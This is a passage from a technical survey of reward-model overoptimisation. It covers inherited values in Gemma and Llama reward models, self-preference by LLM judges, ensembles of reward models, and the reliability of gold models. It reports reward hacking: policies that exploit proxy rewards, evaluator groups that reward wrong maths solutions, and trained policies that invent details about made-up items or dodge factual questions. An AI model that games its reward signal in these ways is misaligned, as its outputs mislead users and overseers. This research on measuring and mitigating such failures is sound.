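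The answers came from two dictionaries that psychologists compiled to measure values in text. The first, the Big Two, separates agency (individual goals, as in "success" or "skills") from communion (relationships, as in "love" or "friends"). The second covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers compared how each model ranked 263 words from the first and 2,040 from the second.

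When prompted for the best thing, Llama models ranked agency words higher than Gemma models did, and Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the models were prompted for the worst thing. The effect was moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks followed bell curves, a random draw from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

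The difference between Gemma and Llama models was easier to see among the highest-scoring answers, which optimisation pushes a policy towards. A Gemma model's ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words. Even the Llama models had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3.

The second dictionary gave less consistent results. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma models did, and Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care words clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. Llama models ranked authority words higher for both questions, so they may give those words higher scores whatever the question.

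### Tracing the difference to its source

If the base models caused these differences, the same pattern should appear in them before any reward training. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that a 2B Gemma model and a 3B Llama model assigned to 82 nouns from the Big Two. They found the same split in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, so instruction tuning alone cannot have produced it.

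They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. With a penalty $\lambda$ for drift, the policy that best trades reward against drift is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r = \lambda \log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$, plus a constant for each prompt. With Gemma as $\pi_0$ and Llama as $\pi^*$, this is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The plain ratio gives extreme values for junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers weighted it by the token's average probability:

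$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is Gemma's probability for a token and $q$ is Llama's. To test the measure, they trained a Gemma model to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure recovered all ten.

Of the 85,517 tokens the two vocabularies share, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1B to 70B) with Gemma 2 models (2B to 27B), and the gap generally grew with model size. This comparison used only one prompt, but it suggests that using a larger gold model wouldn't reduce the influence of inherited values.

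### How much preference data it takes

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the 2B Gemma and the 3B Llama, with the same data and settings for both. When trained on 77,000 Skywork pairs, the Gemma model moved towards agency and the Llama model towards communion, which narrowed the gap between them over roughly the first 4,000 steps. The gap hardly changed over the remaining 5,600 steps and never closed.

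The gap shrank as the number of pairs from another dataset grew from 13,000 to 106,000, and the researchers estimate that removing most of it takes about 100,000 pairs or more. The source of the data made little difference. Ono and colleagues used one of the first Skywork reward models as gold. Those models were trained on 80,000 pairs, which by this estimate would be too few to remove most of the gap.

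Two results suggest that 100,000 pairs isn't a general threshold. A reward model built on Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma one, and it still differed from the Llama model after 106,000 pairs. Another group's Gemma and Llama reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. However, that group kept each language model's original last layer and used a training method that preserves the model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its values.

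These experiments used small models and one-word answers. In the earlier study, a search for high-scoring longer answers gave similar results, but these were not formally tested. The experiments also had no human standard for how much agency or communion is right. If the Gemma and Llama models converge, the preference data has overridden the influence of their base models, but that data may itself be biased.

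### Judges that favour their relatives

A gold model could also favour policies related to it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied this in LLM judges. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of a pretrained 7B Mistral model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the resulting "students" against one another. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, two of the judges gave these win rates:

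| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge picked its own student as the winner. GPT-4o's student won 55.1% of the time when GPT-4o was the judge, which is 19.9% higher in relative terms than its average of 45.95% across the two judges. The same calculation gives 16.9% for Gemini's student, and the leakage score is the mean of the two, 18.4%. With the harder Arena-Hard benchmark included, the leakage score averaged 23.6%.

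A high score doesn't show which judge is biased, and a pair of judges with the same bias would score zero. GPT-4o and Llama scored close to zero as a pair, which could mean that neither was biased or that their biases were similar. On 100 questions that three people also judged, Gemini favoured its student models most and Llama least.

Leakage was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers. It fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were close siblings of those models, and to 2.8% when they were older models from the same families. The judges couldn't reliably identify their student models' answers, so explicit recognition doesn't explain the bias. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%.

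Leakage was also much lower, at 5.2%, when the large models only chose between pairs of responses and the students learned from those choices by DPO. This setup is closer to an experiment with a gold model, which labels responses but doesn't write them.

Reward models show a similar tendency. Malik and colleagues had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each group ranked responses from its own base model or close relatives slightly higher than the other groups did, even among reward models trained on the same data. The training data also had an effect, since reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which included responses from a Tulu model, favoured Tulu's responses more. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) estimated the preference for responses from the same model family at about 0.1 standard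 deviations and found that it did not grow under optimisation.

A fixed premium cancels out when the policies being compared share a base model, but not when a Llama gold model compares a Llama policy with a Qwen one. If those two policies are nearly equal in quality, the premium could decide which scores higher.

### Base model against preference data

Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on either Tulu or Skywork preference data. The table, calculated from their published benchmark scores, gives a rough comparison of the effects of the data and the starting model. It shows how many points the score changed on average when only one of them changed.

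| Skill on RewardBench 2 | Different preference data | Different starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on the question | 15.3 | 4.0 |
| Factual accuracy | 10.9 | 2.3 |
| Safety | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| Maths | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Following precise instructions | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Treating equally good answers alike | 4.9 | 8.4 |

The data mattered more for the first three skills, and the starting model mattered at least as much for the rest. Three of the five starting models are stages of the same Tulu recipe, so the last column probably understates the difference between families. These are also differences in skill, not in values. The preference data is probably the larger concern for a gold model that judges factual answers, but the starting model deserves as much attention for open questions with several good answers.

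Better labels can reduce an inherited bias, but only if the paired responses differ in the value concerned. General preference data rarely contrasts agency with communion directly, which may be why it took about 100,000 pairs to close the gap between Gemma and Llama. Pairs that differ only in the inherited value might correct it with as little data as Zhang, Xiong and colleagues needed to create a preference for lists, though none of these studies tried it. Developers would first have to know which value to correct, and then ask people how much of it they want.

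## Which errors does an ensemble of reward models remove, and which does it keep?

Developers who don't know which bias a base model has passed on can try to reduce it by scoring every response with several reward models and combining the scores. Such an ensemble cancels much of the error that varies between members, but it keeps any error they all share, however many members it has. Reward models with the same base model and preference data can share a lot of error, and a gold model can hide part of this shared error.

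### Four ways to combine scores

Suppose $k$ reward models give a response the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$. Researchers usually combine them by taking the mean, the median (the middle score), the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i \qquad r_{\text{median}} = \mathrm{median}(r_1, \dots, r_k) \qquad r_{\text{min}} = \min_i r_i$$

$$r_{\text{penalised}} = r_{\text{mean}} - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(r_i - r_{\text{mean}}\right)^2$$

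The sum in the last formula, divided by $k$, is the variance of the members' scores, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. Some researchers subtract the standard deviation instead.

The four rules can each pick a different response. In this invented example, three reward models score four responses, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Median | Minimum | Penalised mean |
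|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 1 | 4.00 | 2 | 1 | −2.33 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 | 5 | 0 | 0.56 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.50 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.25 |

The mean picks A because one very high score outweighs two low ones. The median picks B, since it ignores how far the lowest score lies below the others. The minimum picks C, the only response that no model scores below 3. The penalised mean picks D, which has a slightly lower minimum than C but a higher average.

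Coste and colleagues point out that a policy can raise the ensemble's mean score by exploiting one faulty member, even if the others score the response accurately. Using the minimum score instead prevents this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response, but it also rejects good responses that one member underrates.

The minimum and the median work only if the members' scores have a common zero point, which the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't provide. If one member scores every response to a prompt ten points lower than the others, the minimum is always that member's score, and the ensemble acts as a single model. The same shift wouldn't change which response has the highest mean. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google address the lack of a common zero point by adding a small training penalty on the square of $r^+ + r^-$, the sum of the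 scores for the preferred and rejected responses. This pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero in every member.

### What averaging cancels

Let $q$ be the true quality of a response, and let member $i$ give it the score $q + e_i$. Suppose that every member's error has the variance $\sigma^2$ and that the errors of any two members have the correlation $\rho$. The variance of the mean error $\bar e$ is the sum of $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, divided by $k^2$:

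$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{k}$$

Only the second term shrinks as the ensemble grows. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.6$, five members lower the variance from 1 to 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68. Fifty members lower it to 0.608, and adding more can't bring it below 0.6. If the errors were uncorrelated, five members would lower it to 0.2.

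Dividing $\sigma^2$ by this variance gives $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$, the number of independent models that would do equally well. For the five models in the example, that number is about 1.5. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) also got about 1.5 for a real panel of four reward models. They didn't know the true quality, so they measured errors against another reward model. They prove that independent noise in such a reference is indistinguishable from an error shared by the whole panel, so the real number could be higher than 1.5. It could also be lower, because any bias the panel shares with the reference doesn't count as an error.

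Each member's error is the sum of a part $c$ that all members share and a part $u_i$ that is specific to member $i$. The mean score is then $q + c + \bar u$, and the minimum is $q + c + \min_i u_i$. The shared part also raises the median by exactly $c$, and it raises the penalised mean by the same amount because adding a constant to every score doesn't change their variance. If every member gives two undeserved points to any answer with a list, the ensemble does too, whichever of these rules it uses.

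Disagreement between members doesn't reveal a shared error either, because the variance of their scores depends only on the $u_i$. Close agreement can mean that the members are all right or all wrong in the same way. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the members' scores can distinguish these cases, since moving $c$ from the errors into the true quality leaves every score unchanged. Finding a shared error therefore requires evidence about quality beyond the scores.

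*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (May 2026) provides a formal reason to expect ensembles to help. It proves that if a proxy's preferences are close enough to the gold reward's on the starting policy's responses, the gains from optimising the proxy carry over to the gold reward. It then derives how quickly the average of several reward models gets closer to the gold reward as more models are added, though any error the models share limits how close the average can get.

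Optimisation makes the remaining error matter more. For normally distributed errors with variance $v$, Afrin and Shihab show that the highest score among $n$ sampled responses overstates that response's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln n}$ on average, apart from any offset common to all responses. With 100 draws, this limit is 3.0 for a single model with $v = 1$ and 2.5 for the five-member ensemble with $v = 0.68$. In this example, the ensemble only postpones the problem, because its limit also reaches 3.0 at about 870 draws, roughly nine times as many.

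### Five proxies that differed only in their seeds

In 2023, Coste and colleagues published the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization in language models. A 1.4B Pythia model wrote pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and AlpacaFarm's 7B gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers trained five proxy reward models on the same labels, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training pairs. They then repeated the experiment with 25% of the labels flipped.

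In best-of-n with proxies of 44 million parameters, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all gave higher gold scores than the average single proxy, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With the minimum or the penalty, the gold score didn't fall even when the best response was picked from 12,500, but with the mean it fell when the labels were noisy.

The percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on the gold model's zero point. The win rates are clearer. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensemble's choice above a single proxy's on about 58% of prompts.

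In reinforcement learning without a drift penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing its variance made the decline in gold score smaller but didn't prevent it. Adding a drift penalty of 0.01 prevented the decline with no notable loss of gold score. A single proxy needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, and that larger penalty removed much of the gain. Enlarging the ensemble from four members to five made little difference.

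Two details suggest that the ensembles were removing errors specific to individual members. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold while a policy trained on their mean, so the policy had moved towards responses that some members overrated and others didn't. With the variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%. Policies also overoptimized some proxies more than others, even with clean labels, and the proxies' loss on held-out pairs didn't predict which ones would fail. Some failed even though their losses were lower than that of a proxy that didn't. An ensemble is useful here because nobody can tell in advance which seed will produce a bad proxy.

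The sample answers show that factual errors can survive an ensemble. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained on a single proxy repeatedly called the airport a "major hub", and the ensembles' policies didn't. But the ensembles' answers put Seattle–Tacoma airport 10.7, 17.6, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away, depending on the rule and the optimisation method, and at most one of these distances can be right. Coste and colleagues describe the ensembles' sample answers as strong, but their measurements would have detected an invented distance only if the gold model did.

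### Human labels and separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues ran a larger study later in 2023, with reward models trained mostly on human preferences. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. Two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, used human preference labels. The third rewarded summaries for being faithful to a news article, using a dataset on whether one text follows from another.

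The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out data. On Reddit summaries, the 3B models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed, and 40% of the time if they didn't.

Models with the same pretraining also shared much of their overrating. When a 3B model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 points higher than a randomly drawn summary. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining seed but a different fine-tuning seed, and 1.68 when scored by models with a different pretraining seed. If 1.68 is taken as the true gain, scoring with a model that shared the pretraining removed only about half of the overrating. Even 1.68 is probably too high, because all 25 models were trained on the same preference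 data.

The researchers then compared ensembles of five members that differed in their pretraining seeds with ensembles that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. A larger T5 reward model compared the selected responses with those of the starting policy. These are the win rates with 3B reward models and the mean score:

| Reward model | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 |
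|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

On the summaries, using five pretraining seeds cut losses by about a third, from 14.7% of the time to 10%. A bigger model can provide much of the same gain. Five separately pretrained 770M models, with 3.85 billion parameters between them, won 85.0% of the time, about the same as a single 3B model.

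How the ensemble combined its members' scores mattered less than which members it had. With five pretraining seeds at the largest size, the mean won 90.0% of the time on summaries and the minimum won 88.3%. The minimum and the standard-deviation penalty did slightly better than the mean only with the smaller models. Coste and colleagues found the minimum and the penalty safer than the mean, but their proxies were much smaller and their labels noisier, so their ensemble members probably varied more.

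In reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. With 220M reward models on Reddit summaries, weakening the drift penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 let the policy optimize harder. The evaluator's score then fell by 1.39 points with a single reward model, by 0.92 with an ensemble of five models with different fine-tuning seeds, and by 0.45 with an ensemble of five with different pretraining seeds. With 3B reward models, the score didn't fall, even with a single model.

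### Habits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also measured how often the trained policies wrote lists. In the assistant task, the share of answers with a list rose to about 50%, both for the ensemble of pretraining seeds and for three of its five members. Only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data contained lists, so the increase had no obvious basis in the labels.

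On Reddit summaries, the ensemble's policy doubled the length of its output and copied passages from the post that were about twice as long as before. Human raters had slightly preferred longer summaries with more copying, and training turned this into a large preference. When the reward was for faithfulness, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary that claims less has fewer chances to be wrong, so every member of the ensemble rewarded this change, and so did the ensemble as a whole.

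The researchers think the ensemble members extrapolated in the same way. Ensembles estimate their own uncertainty reasonably well near the borderline between good and bad responses, where the training pairs lie. Responses from a heavily optimised policy lie far from any training pair, and the members can all give them similarly high scores.

No people judged these responses, and some of the changes may not be faults. Human raters elsewhere have strongly preferred structured answers, so a policy that uses lists half the time could be giving people what they want. Dropping the numbers from a news summary is more clearly a loss. The ensemble couldn't correct either habit because none of its members penalized it.

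### Why a gold model makes ensembles look better

Both studies found that an ensemble beats a single reward model and reduces overoptimization, but they disagree about how much remains. Coste and colleagues conclude that using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing its variance practically eliminates overoptimization in best-of-n, while Eisenstein and colleagues found clear remnants. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute their more cautious conclusions to human labels, their two kinds of ensemble, and their search for specific faults. They also trained policies roughly to convergence at every drift penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues took their results from checkpoints along a run, when a policy may not yet have found everything it could exploit. That difference probably isn't decisive, because a longer run of 10,000 steps in the earlier study still showed no decline.

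The source of the labels matters most for judging gold models. Suppose again that the gold model's bias has a variance of 0.2 and that a proxy's error in copying the gold model has a variance of 0.1. If all proxies share 0.02 of that 0.1 and the other 0.08 depends on the seed, averaging five proxies reduces the variance of the copying error to 0.02 + 0.08/5 = 0.036.

| Error relative to | One proxy | Five proxies | Share removed |
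|---|---|---|---|
| The gold model | 0.100 | 0.036 | 64% |
| People | 0.300 | 0.236 | 21% |

Every proxy inherits the gold model's bias, so in an experiment with these proxies the ensemble would appear to remove almost two thirds of the error when it had removed about a fifth.

The ensemble still helps people in this example, but much less than the gold score suggests. Five proxies are therefore likely to beat one by human preferences too, but overoptimization may not disappear as it does by the gold score.

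The numbers above are invented, and the real size of the effect is unknown. A gold model still exposes some of the errors that proxies share. The proxies in the 2023 experiment came from the Pythia models, so any mistake they inherited from Pythia lowered their gold score unless the gold model made the same mistake. But when Eisenstein and colleagues used an LLM judge that hadn't been trained on the preference data, it detected more overoptimization than their T5 evaluator had.

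Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, trained their proxies on AlpacaFarm's human labels rather than on labels from the gold model. Their gold model was a 13B Llama 2 reward model trained on the same human labels, so it could share the proxies' mistakes. They kept the drift penalty at 0.01, the setting at which Coste and colleagues' ensembles had shown no decline. Their own method, which merges several specialised copies of a network's layers into one, generally got higher gold scores than ensembles of four seeds, but its gold score also fell after reaching a peak. That decline fits the idea that human labels leave more shared error than gold labels, though the two studies' reward models differed in many other ways.

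Researchers could measure the effect properly by having people and a gold model label the same pairs, training five proxies on each set of labels, and asking people to compare the resulting policies, but none of these studies did this.

### Ensembles tested against correct answers

Tests on maths problems don't need a gold model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school maths problems using rewards from a group of models that evaluated its solutions. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With further training, the group's reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The language model had found patterns of reasoning that most evaluators approved of, although the solutions were wrong.

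Afrin and Shihab tested milder optimisation on similar problems. A very small language model, which solves about 3% of them, wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and five reward models from several families scored the solutions. On the 120 test problems, selecting the solution with the highest mean score gave a correct one 10% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the best single model, which was chosen beforehand on other problems. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the 32, so the ensemble usually missed a correct solution when there was one.

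More elaborate rules for combining scores didn't help noticeably. Taking the minimum, penalising disagreement and giving less weight to members with correlated errors each picked a correct solution 10.8% of the time. With only 120 problems, the researchers couldn't distinguish any of these from the plain mean. Using five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), averaged over all possible choices of model. The ensemble also overstated the quality of its picks much less than single models did. Measuring only the gap between the proxy's score and the true quality would therefore make the ensemble look better than counting correct answers would.

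### Cheaper ensembles and what their members share

The 2023 studies used reward models of at most 3 billion parameters. At larger sizes, running several complete models takes a lot of compute. Fu and Xue found that an ensemble of four 1.1B models took about four times as long as a single model, both to train and to score a batch of responses. Much of the later work therefore tries to get the benefit of an ensemble from something closer to a single network.

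In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) attached three scoring heads to a single 1.3B OPT network, so the ensemble members shared almost all their parameters. They used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. A policy trained on this reward avoided much of the decline they saw with a single head, and its gold score was similar to that of a policy trained with three complete reward models. Training the three-headed model took one pass through the data, compared with three for the full ensemble.

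This result is surprisingly good, since the heads use the same internal representation and can't disagree about anything it leaves out. Part of the reason may be that the gold model, a 6.7B model from the same OPT family, shared some of the mistakes that the three heads had in common.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) used ten heads on a frozen 2B Gemma network to decide how far a policy could move. They multiplied the usual drift penalty by the variance $\sigma^2$ of the ten scores, so that the policy earned

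$$\bar r(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

and paid more for favouring responses on which the heads disagreed. They trained 80 small GPT-2 policies this way and 80 with an ordinary penalty, using FsfairX as the gold model. The estimated risk of ending up no better than the starting policy fell from 29% to 5%. The average gold score hardly changed (0.34 against 0.31, a difference well within chance). The penalty made bad runs rarer without making the typical run better, which is what one would expect from a method that removes random error.

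Another approach averages the models' parameters instead of their scores. If member $i$ has the parameters $\phi_i$, the combined model has the parameters

$$\bar\phi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\phi_i$$

and is as fast as any single member. When the members' parameters are close together, its score is approximately the mean of their scores, because each member's small deviation from $\bar\phi$ changes the score roughly in proportion and the deviations add up to zero. Weight averaging should therefore keep the same shared errors as an ordinary mean. It also limits which models one can combine. Separately pretrained networks generally store similar information in different places, so averaging their parameters would scramble it. That rules out the kind of diversity that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful.

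| Members differ in | They still share |
|---|---|
| Scoring head | The whole network beneath it and the preference data |
| Fine-tuning seed | The pretrained network and the preference data |
| Pretraining seed | The architecture, the source of the pretraining text and the preference data |
| Model family | Often the preference data, and much of the pretraining text |

Fu and Xue's merged model is a more elaborate form of weight averaging. They make eight copies of certain layers, train the copies so that different inputs rely on different ones, and average them back into one network, which scores as fast as an ordinary reward model. An LLM judge preferred the policy trained on their best version to one trained on the mean of four seeds in 22.0% of cases, preferred the reverse in 17.6%, and called the rest ties. Another version of the merged model lost to the same ensemble, by 11.8% to 17.1%.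 Merging clearly saves computing time over the ensemble, but the difference in quality is small. The reward models were also weak. On one set of human preferences about helpfulness, the single model matched people's choices 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the ensembles matched them about 55% of the time.

Ensemble members can also differ in their preference data. Wolf and colleagues trained policies over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote new responses to 1,000 prompts, the gold model labelled them, and a new proxy learned from the labels. They compared the newest proxy alone with three ways of combining all the proxies so far: taking the mean of their scores, taking the minimum, or averaging their weights. With 70M proxies, none of these combinations did significantly better overall than the newest proxy alone. With 160M proxies, the mean and the minimum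 improved considerably.

Training one proxy on the pooled labels from every round worked best, although the mean and the minimum came close by the fourth round with the larger proxies. Each round added labels for responses that the latest policy wrote, and these labels can correct a mistake even if every earlier proxy made it. But the gold model supplied all the labels, so they could not correct its own mistakes.

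## Is a gold standard made of several models more trustworthy than one?

Researchers can guard against one gold model's mistakes by averaging the scores of several gold models, or by checking the gold scores against a judge from another source. As with ensembles of proxy models, neither safeguard helps with mistakes that all the models make. Such shared mistakes are common even among models from different companies.

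### An evaluator that learned from the same data

*Helping or Herding?* compares two ways of judging the same policies. The first is the large T5 reward model behind the win rates in the previous section. It matched 79.5% of held-out human choices between Reddit summaries, about eight percentage points more than the 3B reward models, but it was trained on the same preference data as the smaller models and might have made the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM-2, a large Google language model that was not trained on this data. For each prompt, they gave PaLM-2 the trained policy's response and the starting policy's response in both orders, sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority.

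Both evaluators rated the ensembles above single reward models, but their results differed on how much damage heavy optimisation had done. For policies trained against a single 3B reward model, the T5 evaluator's average score for Reddit summaries rose from 0.79 to 1.59 to 1.73 as the researchers weakened the drift penalty from 0.1 to 0.03 to 0.01. PaLM-2's ratings showed more overoptimisation in the reinforcement learning runs, where win rates fell as the KL divergence grew. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that an evaluator can overestimate performance if it was trained on the same preference data as the proxies.

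The comparison doesn't prove that the shared data was responsible. PaLM-2 also had different pretraining and scored responses using a prompt instead of a learned scoring layer. In the assistant task, the policy was itself a small PaLM-2 model, so the judge might have given responses lower scores for drifting from a familiar style. No people judged the responses, so PaLM-2 could also have scored them too low.

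Still, the result is a warning about the standard set-up, where the link is even closer because the gold model itself labels the proxies' training data. Detecting the gold model's biases requires an evaluator that wasn't used to produce those labels.

### Two gold models and three outside judges

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues used both safeguards. Their gold score averaged the scores of two 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 models, one built on Qwen3 and one on Llama 3.1. They first put both models' scores on a common scale, using responses from three small starting policies (Qwen, Llama and OLMo). They then used the average to label about 111,500 pairs of these policies' responses and trained proxies from the same three families on the labels.

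They checked the gold score with two judges from Google's Gemma 4 family, on 444 pairs, and with Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Comparison | Pairs on which both chose the same response |
|---|---|
| Qwen-based and Llama-based gold model | 91.4% |
| Gold score and Gemma 4 26B | 85.4% |
| Gold score and Gemma 4 31B | 86.4% |
| Gold score and Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.0% of the pairs Haiku decided |

The Haiku figure overstates its agreement with the gold score. When shown 294 pairs in both orders, Haiku picked the response in the same position both times for 23.8% of them, and the researchers treated these cases as undecided. Counting them as half agreement lowers Haiku's agreement with the gold score to about 79%.

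Wang and colleagues write that agreement among reward models and judges from five families supports the gold score. But the gold models and judges come from only four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Claude). The fifth is presumably OLMo, which the study used only for policies and proxies. The OLMo proxies learned from the gold labels, so their agreement with the gold score isn't independent support.

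### What averaging two gold models removes

Averaging the two gold models' scores changes little because the scores already have a correlation of 0.925. If each model's scores have a variance of 1, 0.925 of that variance is common to both models and 0.075 is specific to each. Averaging halves the specific part to about 0.04 and leaves the common part unchanged. The common part contains whatever the models have correctly learned about human preferences, plus every bias they share.

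Both gold models come from a series of eight that Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI trained on data from one project. People verified only a small fraction of that project's labels, and a mistake in the labels could have affected both models. Using a different base model helps against biases from pretraining but not against biases in the preference data.

The study includes a bias that averaging does reduce. The Qwen-based gold model scored Qwen responses about 0.05 standard deviations higher than the Llama-based one did. If the Llama-based model was right about them, averaging halves the error to 0.025. But comparing the two models can't reveal a bias they share, because if both overrated Qwen responses by a further 0.1, the difference would still be 0.05. Both models gave Qwen responses the highest average scores of the three families, which the researchers attribute to better quality.

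Researchers can also use a second gold model to test whether a finding depends on the first. Wang and colleagues measured the proxies' preference for their own model family after subtracting the gold score. They found this preference with either gold model alone and concluded that the gold models' own families hadn't caused it. But before any selection, all the proxies scored the same responses, so subtracting the same gold score from each left the differences between them unchanged, and switching gold models could hardly have altered the result. The check is more informative for best-of-n, where different proxies pick different responses.

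Using more families doesn't guarantee a reliable average either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* trained a policy on the average reward from evaluators in four families (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral), and that reward kept rising while accuracy on maths problems fell. A researcher who had used the average as the gold score would have reported steady improvement. Training directly on the average is, however, a harsher test than a gold model normally faces.

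### What the policies learned

In Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the proxy score kept rising over 600 steps while the gold score levelled off. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. The gold score never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak, which suggests the policies had stopped improving without getting much worse.

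The changes were larger in responses to direct questions. The researchers asked each policy 300 ordinary factual questions and 300 about studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that they had made up. An honest response to a question about a made-up item would be that the policy cannot verify it.

| Policy | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about made-up items |
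|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen, trained on the Qwen proxy | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama, trained on the Qwen proxy | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen, trained on the Llama proxy | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, trained on the Llama proxy | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen proxy rewarded confident, specific answers, and the policies trained on it invented details almost every time. The Llama proxy rewarded answers that looked diligent, and its policies typically explained how to look an answer up instead of giving one. Both proxies were trained on pairs from the same pool and had the same accuracy on held-out gold labels (79.8%).

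The gold models could detect at least one of these faults. They scored invented details in the starting policies' answers 0.80 to 1.12 standard deviations lower than honest uncertainty. But few of the prompts used to track the gold score were about things that don't exist, so a policy could get worse at such questions with little effect on its average score. Adding a third gold model to score the same responses would not have solved this problem.

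The made-up items also provide a kind of evidence that the agreement figures lack. The researchers told the 31B Gemma judge that the items didn't exist, so it could label the answers without having to know this itself. They checked 50 of the labels by hand and found one borderline mistake.

### When the gold score and the judges disagree

Coste and colleagues found that using the lowest score in an ensemble reduces overoptimization, as measured by the gold model. Wang and colleagues tried a version with two proxies from different families and used the Gemma judges to compare the final responses with the starting policy's.

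| Reward for the Qwen policy | Gold score | Win rate over the starting policy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen proxy alone | 1.67 | 66.6% | 424 |
| Lower score of two proxies | 1.78 | 61.4% | 728 |
| Qwen proxy with a length penalty | 1.27 | 60.4% | 152 |

The two-proxy minimum was an improvement according to the gold score, and the share of the proxy gain without a matching gold gain fell from 41% to 22%. But the judges' verdicts showed that the minimum made the policy worse. The length penalty lowered both measures, so the evaluators disagreed about only one of the two remedies.

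We would expect this pattern if the minimum mainly corrects the proxies' errors in copying the gold score while the policy still exploits a bias in the gold score itself. Length might be part of that bias. The shorter response won in 55.6% of the training pairs, so the gold models didn't favour longer answers there, but their scores for Qwen policies rose slightly with length during training. At the rate measured for the single-proxy runs, the extra length would explain about 0.03 of the 0.11-point rise in gold score.

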